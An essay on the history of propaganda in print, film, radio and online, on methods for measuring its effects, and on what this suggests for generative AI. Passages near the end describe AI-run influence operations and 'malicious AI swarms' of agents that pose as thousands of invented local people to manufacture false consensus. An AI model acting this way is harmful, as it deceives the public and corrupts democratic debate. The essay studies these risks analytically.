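# Propaganda in Print, Film, Radio and the Internet, and What Its History Suggests for AI-Generated Content

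## What propaganda is and how its effects are measured

Propaganda is organised communication meant to influence a public in ways that serve the sender's goals. Governments, parties, churches, armies and companies have used each new mass medium to spread it since the invention of printing. How much they achieved is still disputed, as are the effects of propaganda made with generative AI, computer systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request.

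The word "propaganda" comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1622 set up a congregation "de Propaganda Fide", for spreading the faith. Jowett and O'Donnell (2015), in *Propaganda & Persuasion*, trace the word's bad reputation to the congregation's work against Protestantism. They define propaganda as a "deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions, and direct behavior" in the way the propagandist wants. Under this definition, propaganda doesn't have to be false. The director John Ford filmed the battle of Midway for the US Navy in the Second World War and added scenes of an American family at home. Jowett and O'Donnell count the film as propaganda, though Ford forbade his editor to use the word. Other writers define propaganda more broadly. The French thinker Jacques Ellul included nearly all biased messages, even unconsciously biased ones, which leaves very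 little to compare propaganda with.

Disinformation is a narrower term than propaganda. It means false or misleading content spread by someone who knows it is false or misleading. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* adds intent to harm to the definition, and uses "misinformation" for falsehoods that people share without intending harm. The same story can be either, depending on who spreads it. In the 1980s, Soviet outlets knowingly spread the false claim that the United States had developed the AIDS virus as a weapon, which was disinformation. News media in more than 60 countries carried the claim, and readers who believed it and repeated it to others were spreading misinformation.

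An influence operation is a coordinated campaign to sway public opinion, usually with its sponsor hidden. In June 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, described an operation of Chinese origin that played on Americans' worries about energy prices and new data centres. OpenAI found no evidence that the operation had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity.

Scholars also sort propaganda by what the audience learns about its source:

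- **White** propaganda states its source. Voice of America, the US government's foreign broadcaster, is the standard example.
- **Grey** propaganda leaves the source unclear. In the 1960s Radio Free Europe asked Americans for donations, which it called "truth dollars", while the CIA ran the station, paid for it and denied any connection.
- **Black** propaganda fakes its source. In 1940 a "New English Broadcasting Station" closed its programmes with "God Save the King" and passed for the work of discontented Britons. Germans ran it.

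Jowett and O'Donnell also tie these colours to accuracy, with white propaganda mostly true and black mostly false. But black propaganda can be true. A German station in Stuttgart, fronted by a Frenchman posing as a patriot, correctly told French soldiers that their British allies earned more than they did.

### A short timeline of the media

Each medium changed the terms on which propagandists, and their opponents, could reach a public.

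| Medium | Cost | Reach | Speed | Control of access | Ability to answer back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print (from the 1450s) | Copies far cheaper than handwritten ones | Readers, and people who heard texts read aloud | The pace of transport | Licences and censors, which small presses could evade | Opponents with a press could print a reply |
| Film (from the 1890s) | High to make, low to show again | Mass audiences, including people who could not read | Weeks or months | Studios, cinemas and censors | Almost none |
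| Radio (from the 1920s) | High for the transmitter, nothing for each extra listener | Whole nations at home, and listeners across borders | Immediate | Governments, which licensed stations and jammed foreign ones | Almost none |
| Television (widespread from the 1950s) | Higher than radio | Moving pictures in the home | Immediate | A few channels under state or company control | Very little |
| Internet (public from the 1990s) | Almost nothing to publish | Worldwide, and from person to person | Seconds | Open to most users, except where states or platforms block them | Anyone can reply in public |
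| Generative AI (widespread from 2022) | Almost nothing to produce new material | The internet's reach, in many languages | Seconds to produce as well as to send | AI companies can refuse requests, but not on models that users run themselves | A chatbot can answer each reader |

Control of access has not loosened steadily. West German television reached homes in communist East Germany, but the Chinese government later built a censorship system for the internet, the "Great Firewall". People who misuse AI typically combine it with older methods, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

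### Why effects are hard to measure

View counts show how many people could have taken in a message, but not how it affected them. *Maps Without Destinations* (Langlois-Berthelot and Janin, 2026) defines a campaign's effect as the difference between what people do after it and what they would probably have done without it. Researchers cannot observe what those people would have done without the campaign, so they need to estimate it from an otherwise similar group that did not receive the message.

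Such groups are hard to find because senders pick receptive places and audiences pick messages they already agree with, a habit researchers call selective exposure. The campaign about data centres, for example, appealed to worries that people already had. A survey would therefore probably find that readers of its posts disliked data centres, even if the posts had changed nobody's mind.

Records of exposure are poor too. For most of the twentieth century nobody recorded who heard which broadcast, and people's own accounts are unreliable. Prior (2009), in *The Immensely Inflated News Audience*, compared how much television news Americans said they watched with Nielsen ratings estimates, which do not rely on memory. The survey answers overstated the audience about threefold on average.

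The effects of propaganda are harder to measure in dictatorships, because a government that broadcasts propaganda widely usually jails its critics as well. If people don't protest, they may be convinced or only afraid. Talgatova (2024), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, treats propaganda together with censorship, surveillance and repression.

*Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* (Bateman, Hickok and colleagues, 2021) summarises a review of 82 studies published between 1995 and 2020. Most of the studies followed exposure over days or years. None measured effects over weeks or months, roughly the length of an election campaign.

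### Natural, survey and field experiments

A natural experiment compares people who happened to be exposed to a message with similar people who were not. For instance, hills may block a radio signal from one village but not from a similar one. *Competing for Attention* (2022) applies this method to the American talk-radio host Rush Limbaugh, using differences in where the signal could be received. Similarly, between 1996 and 2000 some American towns got the conservative channel Fox News on cable and others did not, largely for reasons unrelated to local politics. *Persuasion* (2009), a survey of the field by the economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow, reports that across 9,256 towns, the Republican share of the 2000 presidential vote was about half a percentage point higher where the channel was available.

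Differences in reception caused by terrain may not be truly accidental, because hills that block a signal may also keep a village poor, and poverty affects votes. One way to address this is to compare changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, China introduced a new high-school politics curriculum in different provinces at different times, so researchers could compare how much students' views shifted between year groups in provinces that had switched and in provinces that had not. The result is reliable only if views in both sets of provinces would have moved in parallel without the reform.

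In a survey experiment, researchers randomly choose which participants see a message, then ask everyone the same questions. Any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce is the message's effect. The method suits questions such as whether hostile images of Ukraine from Russian media lower Americans' opinion of the country, and researchers know exactly who saw what. But participants look at the message because someone asked them to, often answer minutes later, and report opinions, which they may never act on. DellaVigna and Gentzkow leave most evidence of this kind out of their literature review to focus on behaviour in ordinary life.

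Field experiments use random assignment in everyday settings. In one of the earliest, which the political scientist Harold Gosnell published in 1926, 3,000 Americans got a card reminding them to register to vote and 2,700 did not. Of those who got the card, 42 percent registered, compared with 33 percent of those who did not.

A much larger study addresses the gap in time. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded video creators from August to December 2024. To make sure people watched, the researchers paid some participants $20 for each quiz they passed. Around election time, these paid participants were about 0.1 standard deviations to the left of a comparison group that followed non-political creators. A standard deviation measures how widely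 opinions in a group spread, and a shift of 0.1 would move a person from the middle of the group past about 4 percent of the others.

But part of that gap came from the comparison group moving to the right. Chmel and colleagues suspect that its members spent more time on social media while right-leaning content was doing well there. The study could detect this shift only because it also included a group that received no encouragement.

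Researchers could not randomly assign people to hear wartime hate radio, so most measurements of the effects of the twentieth century's worst propaganda come from natural experiments.

### The persuasion rate

Raw results from such studies are hard to compare because they depend on how many people a message reaches as well as how well it persuades them. In the survey by DellaVigna and Gentzkow, access to Fox News moved vote shares by 0.4 percentage points, access to the independent Russian channel NTV by 2.2 points, and free subscriptions to the *Washington Post* by 11.2 points. These figures alone do not show that the newspaper was almost thirty times as persuasive as Fox News, since the share of people reached may also have differed.

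The persuasion rate corrects for this. It estimates the share of people who change their behaviour because of a message, among those whom the message reached and who were not already convinced:

f = [(yT − yC) / (eT − eC)] × [1 / (1 − y0)]

Here, y is the share of a group who act as the sender wants, and e is the share exposed to the message. T marks the treated group, which had better access to the message, and C marks the control group. y0 is the share who would have acted that way with no message.

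Suppose a party's radio station has a strong signal in one town and a weak signal in another. In the first town, 50 percent of people hear the station and 34 percent vote for the party. In the second, 10 percent hear it and 30 percent vote for the party. Without the station, 29 percent would have voted for the party in either town.

- The difference in votes is 0.34 − 0.30 = 0.04.
- The difference in exposure is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40, and 0.04 / 0.40 = 0.10.
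- The share left to convince is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71, and 0.10 / 0.71 is about 0.14.

So f is about 14 percent. Counting people gives the same answer. Of every 100 people in the first town, 50 hear the station, and 35.5 of those 50 would not have voted for the party without it. The party's vote rises from 29 to 34, and those 5 extra votes are about 14 percent of 35.5.

Researchers seldom know y0. When they don't, DellaVigna and Gentzkow substitute the control group's figure, which would barely change the result here. Adjustments of this kind bring the figures for the three media much closer together, at 11.6 percent for Fox News, 10.2 percent for NTV and 20 percent for the *Washington Post*.

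The formula is sensitive to measurement error because it divides by quantities that can be very small. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of a mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point. If only 10 percent of the target group received it and 80 percent would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 50 percent. A slight error in the measured turnout would greatly change that figure.

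A deeper objection is that f need not be the persuasion rate of any actual population, as Jun and Lee (2018) show in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*. The first half of the formula concerns people whose exposure depended on access, such as those who watch Fox News only if their cable company carries it. The second half uses the share of the whole population still open to persuasion. This mismatch does no harm if everyone responds alike, but if people differ, f mixes two groups and isn't the persuasion rate of either.

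Their test case is the *Washington Post* experiment, with regular newspaper reading as the measure of exposure. The free subscription raised regular reading only from 50 to 56 percent, while the reported Democratic vote rose from 30 to 35 percent. The unrounded figures give an impossible persuasion rate of 110 percent. DellaVigna and Gentzkow had calculated a rate of 20 percent by counting everyone who accepted the subscription as exposed. The sample of 701 people is small, so chance may explain some of the excess, but persuasion rates need careful interpretation because they can change this much with the definition of exposure.

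Jun and Lee recommend reporting a range instead. If the message turns nobody against what it promotes, the *Washington Post* data put the rate for the whole population between 7 and 63 percent. For Fox News, an earlier draft by Jun and Lee gave a range of 1 to 99 percent, which rules out almost nothing. In the invented towns, the range is about 6 to 80 percent. The rate is at the low end if the station would have persuaded none of the people who never tuned in, and at the high end if it would have persuaded all of them. The persuasion rate is still useful for rough comparisons between studies, but it is not the share of a nation that propaganda can win over.

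*Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) distinguishes between forward and backward persuasion rates. The forward rate is the share of the unconvinced whom a message moved. The backward rate is the share of people who acted because of the message, among those who heard it and acted. In the first invented town, if listeners started out like everyone else, 19.5 of the 50 listeners vote for the party, 5 of them because of the radio. The forward rate is then 14 percent and the backward rate 26 percent. A historian who wants to know how much of a party's support among listeners came from its broadcasts needs the backward rate.

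There are four competing views of what the history of propaganda shows. The first is that each new medium gives propagandists new power. The second is that propaganda rarely changes minds. The third is that its effect depends on who controls the medium. The fourth is that its main harm is making people less likely to believe true reports.

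## The view that each new medium gives propagandists new power

On this view, propagandists do best while a medium is new, because the public hasn't yet learned to distrust it. In *Q&A with Professor Nicholas Cull on Propaganda in the AI Age*, the historian Cull (2026) compares AI with movable type, popular newspapers and radio, each of which brought a sudden rush of material meant to stir people up. Cull believes that such manipulation helped cause the Thirty Years War and both world wars.

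### Luther's pamphlets and the witch-hunting manuals

By 1500, about half a century after Gutenberg's first books, European presses had printed more than 12 million volumes, more than scribes had copied in the previous thousand years. In 1517 Martin Luther, a theology professor in the German town of Wittenberg, attacked the Catholic Church's sale of indulgences, which promised to reduce the punishment for sins. He then wrote short pamphlets in German that printers could produce quickly and sell cheaply. His *Sermon on Indulgences and Grace* (1518) went through more than a dozen printings in its first year. Woodcuts spread his message to people who couldn't read. Luther's Catholic opponents were slower to respond and often wrote in Latin, partly because many of them thought it wrong to argue about doctrine in front of laypeople.

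The economist Jared Rubin, in *Printing and Protestants* (2014), estimated that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Printers may have settled in places already open to new ideas, so Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked, to isolate the effect of the press. The estimate holds only if distance from Mainz had no other influence on a city's religion.

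In his book *Nexus* (2024), the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari attacks what he calls the naive view of information, the belief that truth will win if people can publish freely. In an interview about the book, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he argues that truth is hard to find, complicated and often painful, while fiction is easy to produce, simple and pleasing. On this view, more information favours fiction unless institutions such as universities, courts and newspapers do the hard work of finding out what is true.

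Yuval Noah Harari's main evidence is the European witch hunts, which he calls "a catastrophe caused by the spread of toxic information" in a passage quoted in *AI futures* (2026). Between 1450 and 1750, European authorities prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. In the 1480s the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published *The Hammer of the Witches*, which described witches as a conspiracy in league with the devil and told judges how to convict them, with torture and hearsay if necessary. *X Factors* (Cullen, 2025), a review of Harari's *Nexus*, recounts that Kramer's manual far outsold Copernicus's 1543 book on the motions of the planets. The comparison is a little unfair, since Copernicus wrote mathematical astronomy for specialists and Kramer wrote a practical guide for courts.

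Records from 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire between 1400 and 1650 offer a better test. A city's odds of holding its first witch trial were about 30 percent higher when printers had issued 1.7 more editions of Kramer's manual than average over the previous ten years. However, cities close to the presses were no more likely to hold trials than cities far away. The count of recent editions is also the same for every city in a given year, so the 30 percent is a difference between periods, not places, and other changes across the region at the time could account for some of it.

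Links between the cities mattered more. Trials nearby made a first trial more likely, and a city one standard deviation above average in its ties to other well-connected trading cities had almost thirteen times the odds of an average city. Magistrates seem to have learned about witches partly from books and then waited to see what their neighbours did. Printing probably sped up the witch hunts, which is roughly what Harari claims, but the worst of them came a century or more after Gutenberg, when print was no longer new.

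### The First World War

The First World War did more than any earlier event to convince people that propaganda was powerful. Britain cut Germany's transatlantic cables in August 1914, so most European war news reached the United States through London. The following month the government opened a secret propaganda bureau at Wellington House. It recruited well-known authors and issued their work through commercial publishers to hide its official source.

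Meanwhile, British newspapers printed many stories of German cruelty in Belgium. In May 1915, days after a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, a committee under Viscount Bryce, a former ambassador to Washington, published a report on these atrocities. It drew on about 1,200 witness statements, many from refugees and none under oath, and the government distributed it in some 30 languages. German troops had killed about 6,500 civilians in Belgium and France in 1914, but the report mixed these killings with lurid tales of mutilation that later investigators could not confirm. In 1917 the press also published a false story about a German "corpse factory". According to an overview in 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war, the question of whether Allied propaganda helped defeat the German army in 1918 is still neglected and contested.

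The American campaign was larger and left better records. President Woodrow Wilson set up the Committee on Public Information a week after the United States entered the war in April 1917, and put the journalist George Creel in charge. In its final report, the Committee on Public Information (1920) avoided the word "propaganda" for its own work, because people associated the word with German lies. It claimed to have used every available medium. It distributed 75 million pamphlets at home, and its artists produced 1,438 drawings for posters and similar material. According to 1914-1918-online's *Propaganda at Home (USA)* (2014), the United States printed more than 20 million war posters, more than all the other countries at war combined.

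Creel's most original tool was the Four Minute Men, volunteers who spoke in cinemas during the four minutes it took to change a reel. Local people vetted the speakers, who wrote their own speeches. The Committee chose the topics and sent out 46 bulletins with suggestions, so audiences heard a national message from someone they might know. About 75,000 volunteers gave 755,190 speeches. According to HistoryNet, the programme cost the government $101,555, or about 13 cents a speech.

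Creel put the total audience at 314 million, in a country of about 110 million people. On average, each American heard about three speeches, though regular cinema-goers must have heard many more. The figure measures reach, as a view count does, and doesn't show what effect the speeches had.

Creel believed the campaign had united the country, and 1914-1918-online agrees that it succeeded in the short term. But critics of the war risked prosecution under the Espionage and Sedition Acts, and newspapers could lose their postal privileges. One library director in Iowa burned the pro-German books people donated. Some of the unity Creel saw must have been fear, and nobody at the time tried to distinguish the two.

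Abroad, the Committee sometimes relied on commercial pressure. German interests had bought nearly all the cinemas in some neutral countries and refused to show American war films. American exporters then agreed to sell films only to buyers who also took some propaganda. The cinemas couldn't survive without Charlie Chaplin and Mary Pickford films, and most gave in. This success for film propaganda came from controlling the supply of films people wanted to see, so we can infer little from it about how persuasive the war films were.

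### What Lippmann, Lasswell and Bernays concluded

The journalist Walter Lippmann, who wrote leaflets for the US Army in France during the First World War, drew an influential lesson from it. He argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that people react to "the pictures in our heads" and not directly to the world. Few Americans had seen Belgium or the trenches, so whoever supplied the pictures could shape their opinion of both. Lippmann called this the "manufacture of consent" and expected psychology and modern communications to make it more effective. He also thought propaganda was impossible without some form of censorship, because the propagandist has to control the public's access to events. The American wartime campaign fits that account well, so the new media explain only part of its influence.

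The political scientist Harold Lasswell, in *Propaganda Technique in the World War* (1927), ranked propaganda with military and economic pressure as one of the three main weapons against an enemy. He classified it by its aims, which were to stir up hatred of the enemy, keep allies, win over neutrals and demoralise the enemy. Lasswell described Wilson's speeches as a "subtle poison" that propagandists injected into the German people, but in the same sentence he credited the Allied armies with forcing the Germans into submission.

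Edward Bernays, who had worked for the Committee, became a pioneer of public relations. In *Propaganda* (1928) he wrote that the success of wartime propaganda had shown businesses and politicians what they could do in peacetime, and he considered the skilled manipulation of opinion a normal part of democracy. Bernays sold this skill for a living, so he had a strong reason to believe in it.

All three knew the campaigns from the inside or had studied them closely, and their accounts of technique are still useful. They had much less evidence about the campaigns' effects, because they had no similar country without a campaign for comparison.

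### The argument step by step

The argument these cases support has four steps:

1. A new medium makes it cheaper to reach people, or makes messages more vivid.
2. Audiences have not yet formed habits of doubt towards it.
3. Propagandists who use it early gain an advantage over their opponents.
4. Defences, such as laws, rival messages and public education, come late.

Each step makes an empirical claim, and some are much easier to check than others. The claim that costs fall is the easiest, since prices and print runs are on record, and for print the evidence is overwhelming. But cheaper messages don't necessarily make persuasion cheaper, and opponents can use the same cheap press. The claim about vividness needs a different test, such as an experiment that gives some people a message as text and others the same message as video.

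This view depends mostly on the claim that people have not yet learned to doubt a new medium. Cull (2026) makes a strong version of the claim in *From World Wars to the Digital Age*, writing that radio audiences between the wars had "no internal defense", much like people facing AI deepfakes today. If so, propaganda should work best on newcomers to a medium and lose force as they gain experience. Cull remembers his grandmother warning him not to believe everything in the papers, a sign that doubt about newspapers had by then become common sense. He also thinks warnings have a limit, because people who learn about a manipulative technique tend to worry about how gullible everyone else is.

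Doubt about the medium may not be enough to protect an audience. In 2024, after floods in North Carolina, many people saw an AI-generated picture of a child in a rescue boat clutching a puppy. When supporters of President Biden pointed out that it was fake, his critics answered that its origin didn't matter. To them, it expressed a claim about the disaster, as a cartoon might. Cull himself says the most powerful propaganda engages with what an audience already thinks, and gives Hitler's use of existing antisemitism as an example. This is a large concession, since a message that works because people already agree with it depends less on a naive audience.

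Researchers can test whether a propagandist's advantage comes from using a medium first by checking whether it shrinks once opponents gain access to the same medium. Luther's head start over his Catholic critics is consistent with an early user's advantage, but early use has not always decided the outcome. Cull notes that most major powers began international radio broadcasts in the late 1920s or early 1930s, while the US government waited until 1942.

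The claim that defences come late rests mostly on dates. American scholars and educators founded the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, which taught the public to recognise propaganda, in 1937, twenty years after Creel's committee began its work. But a delay does harm only if propaganda achieves something in the meantime, so this step in the argument depends on the others.

The choice of cases is also a problem. There has nearly always been a war and a fairly new medium somewhere, so it's easy to find the two together. The Thirty Years War began in 1618, more than 160 years after Gutenberg's first books, although printed newspapers were then only about a decade old. A fair test would also count the new media that weren't followed by a catastrophe.

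### The argument applied to AI

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, made an early, careful attempt to apply this reasoning to language models, AI systems that write text. They expected lower costs to draw in more propagandists and to help firms that run campaigns for hire. They also thought models would write more convincingly than propagandists who know little about the target's language or culture, and might hold personal conversations with individual readers. They expected campaigns to become harder to detect, because investigators often catch them by their copied text, and a model can word every message differently.

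Goldstein and colleagues called the exercise speculative. One of their open questions was when easy-to-use writing tools would reach the public, which the release of ChatGPT had more or less settled two months before they published. They listed four things a propagandist needs: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience that believes it. Language models make the text cheap to produce, but they don't automatically provide the audience.

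*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. Creel needed 75,000 volunteers to deliver a central message in local voices, whereas one operator could use a swarm to do this with thousands of invented local people.

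Such a swarm could map a social network, join the communities that look most receptive and adopt their slang. It could then test many versions of a message, spread the ones that get the best response, and stay for months or years. Schroeder and colleagues see false consensus as the main danger. People judge what is true or acceptable partly by what others seem to think, which is a good guide only if the others think independently. Averaging 100 independent, unbiased guesses cuts the typical error to a tenth of that of a single guess. A hundred accounts under one operator add only one opinion, but a reader who takes them for separate people will give them far too much weight.

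Schroeder and colleagues also doubt that benign swarms could cancel out malicious ones, because honest campaigners can't impersonate people and outrage tends to spread better than civil argument. They present the harms as conditional, though, because platforms could stop rewarding coordinated posts, and growing public scepticism or a return to trusted news outlets could soften the effects. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) discusses the risks for democracy and development in Africa.

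In *Artificial Intelligence*, Harari says he thinks AI breaks the historical pattern, because Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it, whereas AI can produce ideas and make decisions. If he is right, the history of earlier media may lead us to underestimate the danger. But the witch hunts would then also be weaker evidence about AI than he suggests, since they came from a technology he considers fundamentally different.

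How much AI adds to propagandists' power depends largely on why earlier online campaigns had so little effect. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a covert operation on Twitter with human staff. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to its posts, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues note that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and they think its record shows the limits of human labour: high costs, slow output and few chances to test and improve a message. AI removes most of those limits. But if the operation failed because political opinions are hard to change, even a thousand times as many posts might not achieve much more.

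## The view that propaganda rarely changes minds

Sceptics accept that new media carry more messages to more people, but doubt that this does much to change opinions or votes. They argue that people ignore most political messages, choose those they already agree with and reject many of the rest. Much of the best evidence for this view comes from American elections, where researchers have followed voters for months or randomly chosen whom a campaign would contact.

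### The Erie County study

In 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, with Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet, followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the presidential race between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie. Lowery and De Fleur's *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* (1983) describes how interviewers called at every fourth house and the researchers drew four matched groups of 600 people. They interviewed one group every month from May to November to see when each person decided and who switched sides. They interviewed the other three groups only once more each, as a check, and found that repeated questioning made little difference to people's answers.

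About half of the voters had made up their minds by May, before the parties had chosen their candidates. Only about 8 percent switched sides during the campaign. For about another 14 percent, the campaign turned a leaning into a decision. The researchers could often predict that leaning from a person's wealth, religion and whether they lived in town or in the country. Of the people classed as strongly Democratic on these three facts, 83 percent voted Democratic.

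Selective exposure helps explain why so few people switched. Even in the last 12 days, only 54 percent had heard a political talk on the radio and 51 percent had read a front-page campaign story. The people who listened and read the most were the most interested voters, most of whom had already decided. Undecided voters, whom the campaigns most wanted to reach, paid the least attention.

People also mentioned political conversations more often than anything on the radio or in print. Lazarsfeld and his colleagues concluded that ideas often pass from the media to "opinion leaders", who follow politics closely, and from them to everyone else, a process they called the two-step flow. They hadn't planned to study personal influence, so they had less evidence for the theory than its later fame suggests.

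The study had no comparison group that missed the campaign, so it couldn't isolate the effect of propaganda. The war in Europe may have moved some of the switchers, and some loyal voters might have drifted away if their own party had not campaigned. The study also began in May, so it missed the years in which people had formed their loyalties. If the 8 percent who switched had all moved in the same direction, the gap between the candidates would have changed by 16 points, which is more than Roosevelt's national margin of about 10.

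Joseph Klapper, who had worked with Lazarsfeld, summed up this line of research in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960). He concluded that the media rarely change people by themselves. They work alongside family, friends and existing beliefs, and usually strengthen opinions people already hold. Researchers call this the limited effects view. The US Army's *Why We Fight* films fit it well, since they taught recruits facts about the war but hardly changed their willingness to fight. Klapper allowed for exceptions, notably new issues on which people had no opinion to defend. This exception is important for propaganda because it often deals with distant wars and unfamiliar enemies.

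People can also act on a message without changing their minds. In 1943 the singer Kate Smith spent 18 hours on CBS radio selling war bonds to listeners who presumably already wanted to win the war. In *Classic Media Studies from the 1930s and '40s*, Simonson and Archer describe her appeal as enormously successful.

Textbooks often say the limited-effects view defeated an older "magic bullet" theory, in which propaganda affects everyone directly and in the same way. *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars* (Pooley and Socolow, 2013) points out that these textbooks often name no pre-war scholar who believed the older theory. Even Lasswell, who wrote of "subtle poison", credited the Allied armies with Germany's defeat.

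### Experiments on campaign contact

Field experiments have the comparison group that the Erie County study lacked. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 earlier studies of American campaigns with nine new experiments. In the new experiments, canvassers from the organisation Working America gave some voters a persuasive message at the door and others a placebo message. The voters later answered a long survey that they had no reason to connect with the visit.

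Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact in the last two months before a general election had an average effect of about zero on vote choice. Their best guess is that it persuades one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate is one in 175. Earlier contact often had an effect at first, but it faded before election day. Campaigns did better in party primaries and in votes on single policies, and in the policy votes they moved the result by about three points on average. Kalla and Broockman think this is because the ballot in those contests gives voters no party label to follow. In a general election, most voters have such a label, and by the final weeks they have already heard the arguments they are likely to remember.

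These results undermine an old objection to the limited-effects view, that rival campaigns seem weak only because they cancel each other out. An opponent could not have cancelled out the effect of the visits without knowing which voters were visited.

However, the experiments measure the effect of one more leaflet or conversation on top of everything else voters hear. They don't show what would happen if one side stopped campaigning. Kalla and Broockman also had less evidence on television and online advertising. Their estimate of zero effect is compatible with the persuasion rate of about 12 percent for Fox News, because a regular viewer might watch the channel for hours a week and trust it more than a stranger at the door.

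Repetition alone doesn't seem to produce large effects. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, cite an experiment that showed 1.7 million American voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months. The effects were tiny, though the study was large enough to detect them.

### Mercier's argument that people are not gullible

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier offers an evolutionary explanation for these results in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). If people believed whatever they heard, others would exploit them so badly that they would do better to stop listening. Humans depend heavily on communication, so he argues that they must have evolved ways to filter out harmful messages.

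Mercier argues that people first check a message against what they already believe. They tend to reject a message that conflicts with their beliefs unless it comes with a good argument or from someone they have reason to trust. An unknown propagandist usually has neither advantage. On this account, propaganda succeeds mostly when it confirms what people already suspect or gives them an excuse for what they already want to do.

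Simon and Altay support this view with a review covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. People were good at telling true news from false, and they doubted true news more often than they believed false news. But they can still be persuaded. When Queen Elizabeth II died in 2022, nearly everyone believed the news at once because sources they trusted agreed.

A false story that fits people's existing beliefs will pass a check against those beliefs. People also can't easily check reports about places they have never seen, as Lippmann pointed out about Belgium. And propagandists can take advantage of the trust people place in others, as Wellington House did with its commercial publishers. Mercier's argument therefore better explains why it's hard to turn people against their own views than why they would resist a lie about something new.

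### Exaggerated successes

On 30 October 1938, CBS radio broadcast Orson Welles's version of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion partly as a series of news bulletins. The next day the *New York Times* reported "Radio Listeners in Panic". The story became a standard example of the power of radio, and Lowery and De Fleur still wrote that more than a million people had panicked.

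That figure comes from the psychologist Hadley Cantril, who estimated that six million people heard the programme. In a national poll, 28 percent of listeners said they had taken it for news, and 70 percent of those said it had frightened or disturbed them. That is about 1.2 million people, but people can be disturbed without panicking. The pollsters also asked their questions about six weeks later, after newspapers across the country had reported widespread fear. Cantril's team interviewed 135 listeners in depth, all in or near New Jersey, where the Martians were supposed to have landed, and chose 107 of them because the play had scared them.

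Other evidence from the time points to a small audience and a mild reaction. According to Snopes' *War of the Worlds*, a ratings service found that only 2 percent of those it surveyed were listening to Welles. Star Tribune's *'War of the Worlds'* recounts that a Long Island newspaper telephoned 50 people that night and found four listeners, none of them upset. Campbell (2011) adds in the BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic* that newspapers reported no deaths or serious injuries and had a motive to exaggerate, since radio was taking their advertising. CBS had a motive to play down the panic, so its executives' assurances that listeners took the play as a prank deserve some doubt too. Even so, Cantril's own figures imply that about four in five listeners stayed calm.

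"Tokyo Rose" was closer to pure invention. American servicemen in the Pacific told stories of a seductive Japanese broadcaster who knew their units and their secret movements. No broadcaster used the name, and US government monitors said in 1945 that they had never heard it on the air. The servicemen applied it to several English-speaking women. One was Iva Toguri, an American stranded in Japan by the war, who played records and read comic scripts as "Orphan Ann". A US court convicted her of treason in 1949. President Ford pardoned her in 1977, after important witnesses said officials had pressed them to lie.

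Propagandists have reasons to exaggerate their power. In August 1933 Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, said the Nazis could not have taken power, or used it as they had, without radio and the aeroplane. But the party had hardly any access to German radio until Hitler became chancellor that January, and later research found that even Hitler's campaign speeches had won few votes. The historian Clemens Zimmermann objects that such Nazi claims were themselves propaganda, and so can't count as evidence that propaganda worked. Goebbels needed to impress Hitler, defend his ministry's budget and make opponents feel that resistance was useless. He might still have been right about radio after 1933, but his claim is very weak evidence for it.

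A propagandist's enemies often have their own reasons to say that propaganda is powerful. After 1918 General Erich Ludendorff blamed Allied propaganda for undermining the German army, which let him avoid explaining how he had lost. Pfau and Hochfelder, in The Hill's *Difference between World War II and today*, quote Charles Rolo, who monitored German radio in 1940 and called it "the most powerful single instrument of political warfare the world has ever known". But only 5 to 10 percent of American adults had heard any European broadcast, according to a 1941 estimate.

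The psychologist Amy Orben describes a wider pattern in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). People start to worry about a new technology, often because of its supposed effect on the young. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing, as if nobody had studied the previous technology, and before they reach a firm conclusion, public attention has moved to a newer one. Orben finds this cycle in fears about radio dramas, television, video games and social media.

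Fears about faked images have followed a similar course. A 1912 bill in the US Congress would have made it a crime to edit photographs without the subject's consent. But we can't tell from past false alarms whether the latest one is false. Orben's main complaint is that research arrives too late to be useful, which doesn't show that the technologies were harmless.

### Demand for misinformation and the case of AI

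Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, apply the sceptical case to generative AI, arguing that cheaper production will increase the spread of falsehoods only if people want more of them than they can already find. False stories are already free and plentiful online, and most go unnoticed. The average internet user sees very few. A small group of very active people, often strong partisans or people who distrust institutions, consumes most of them. AI doesn't increase the time people have to read, so new falsehoods mostly compete with old ones for the same readers.

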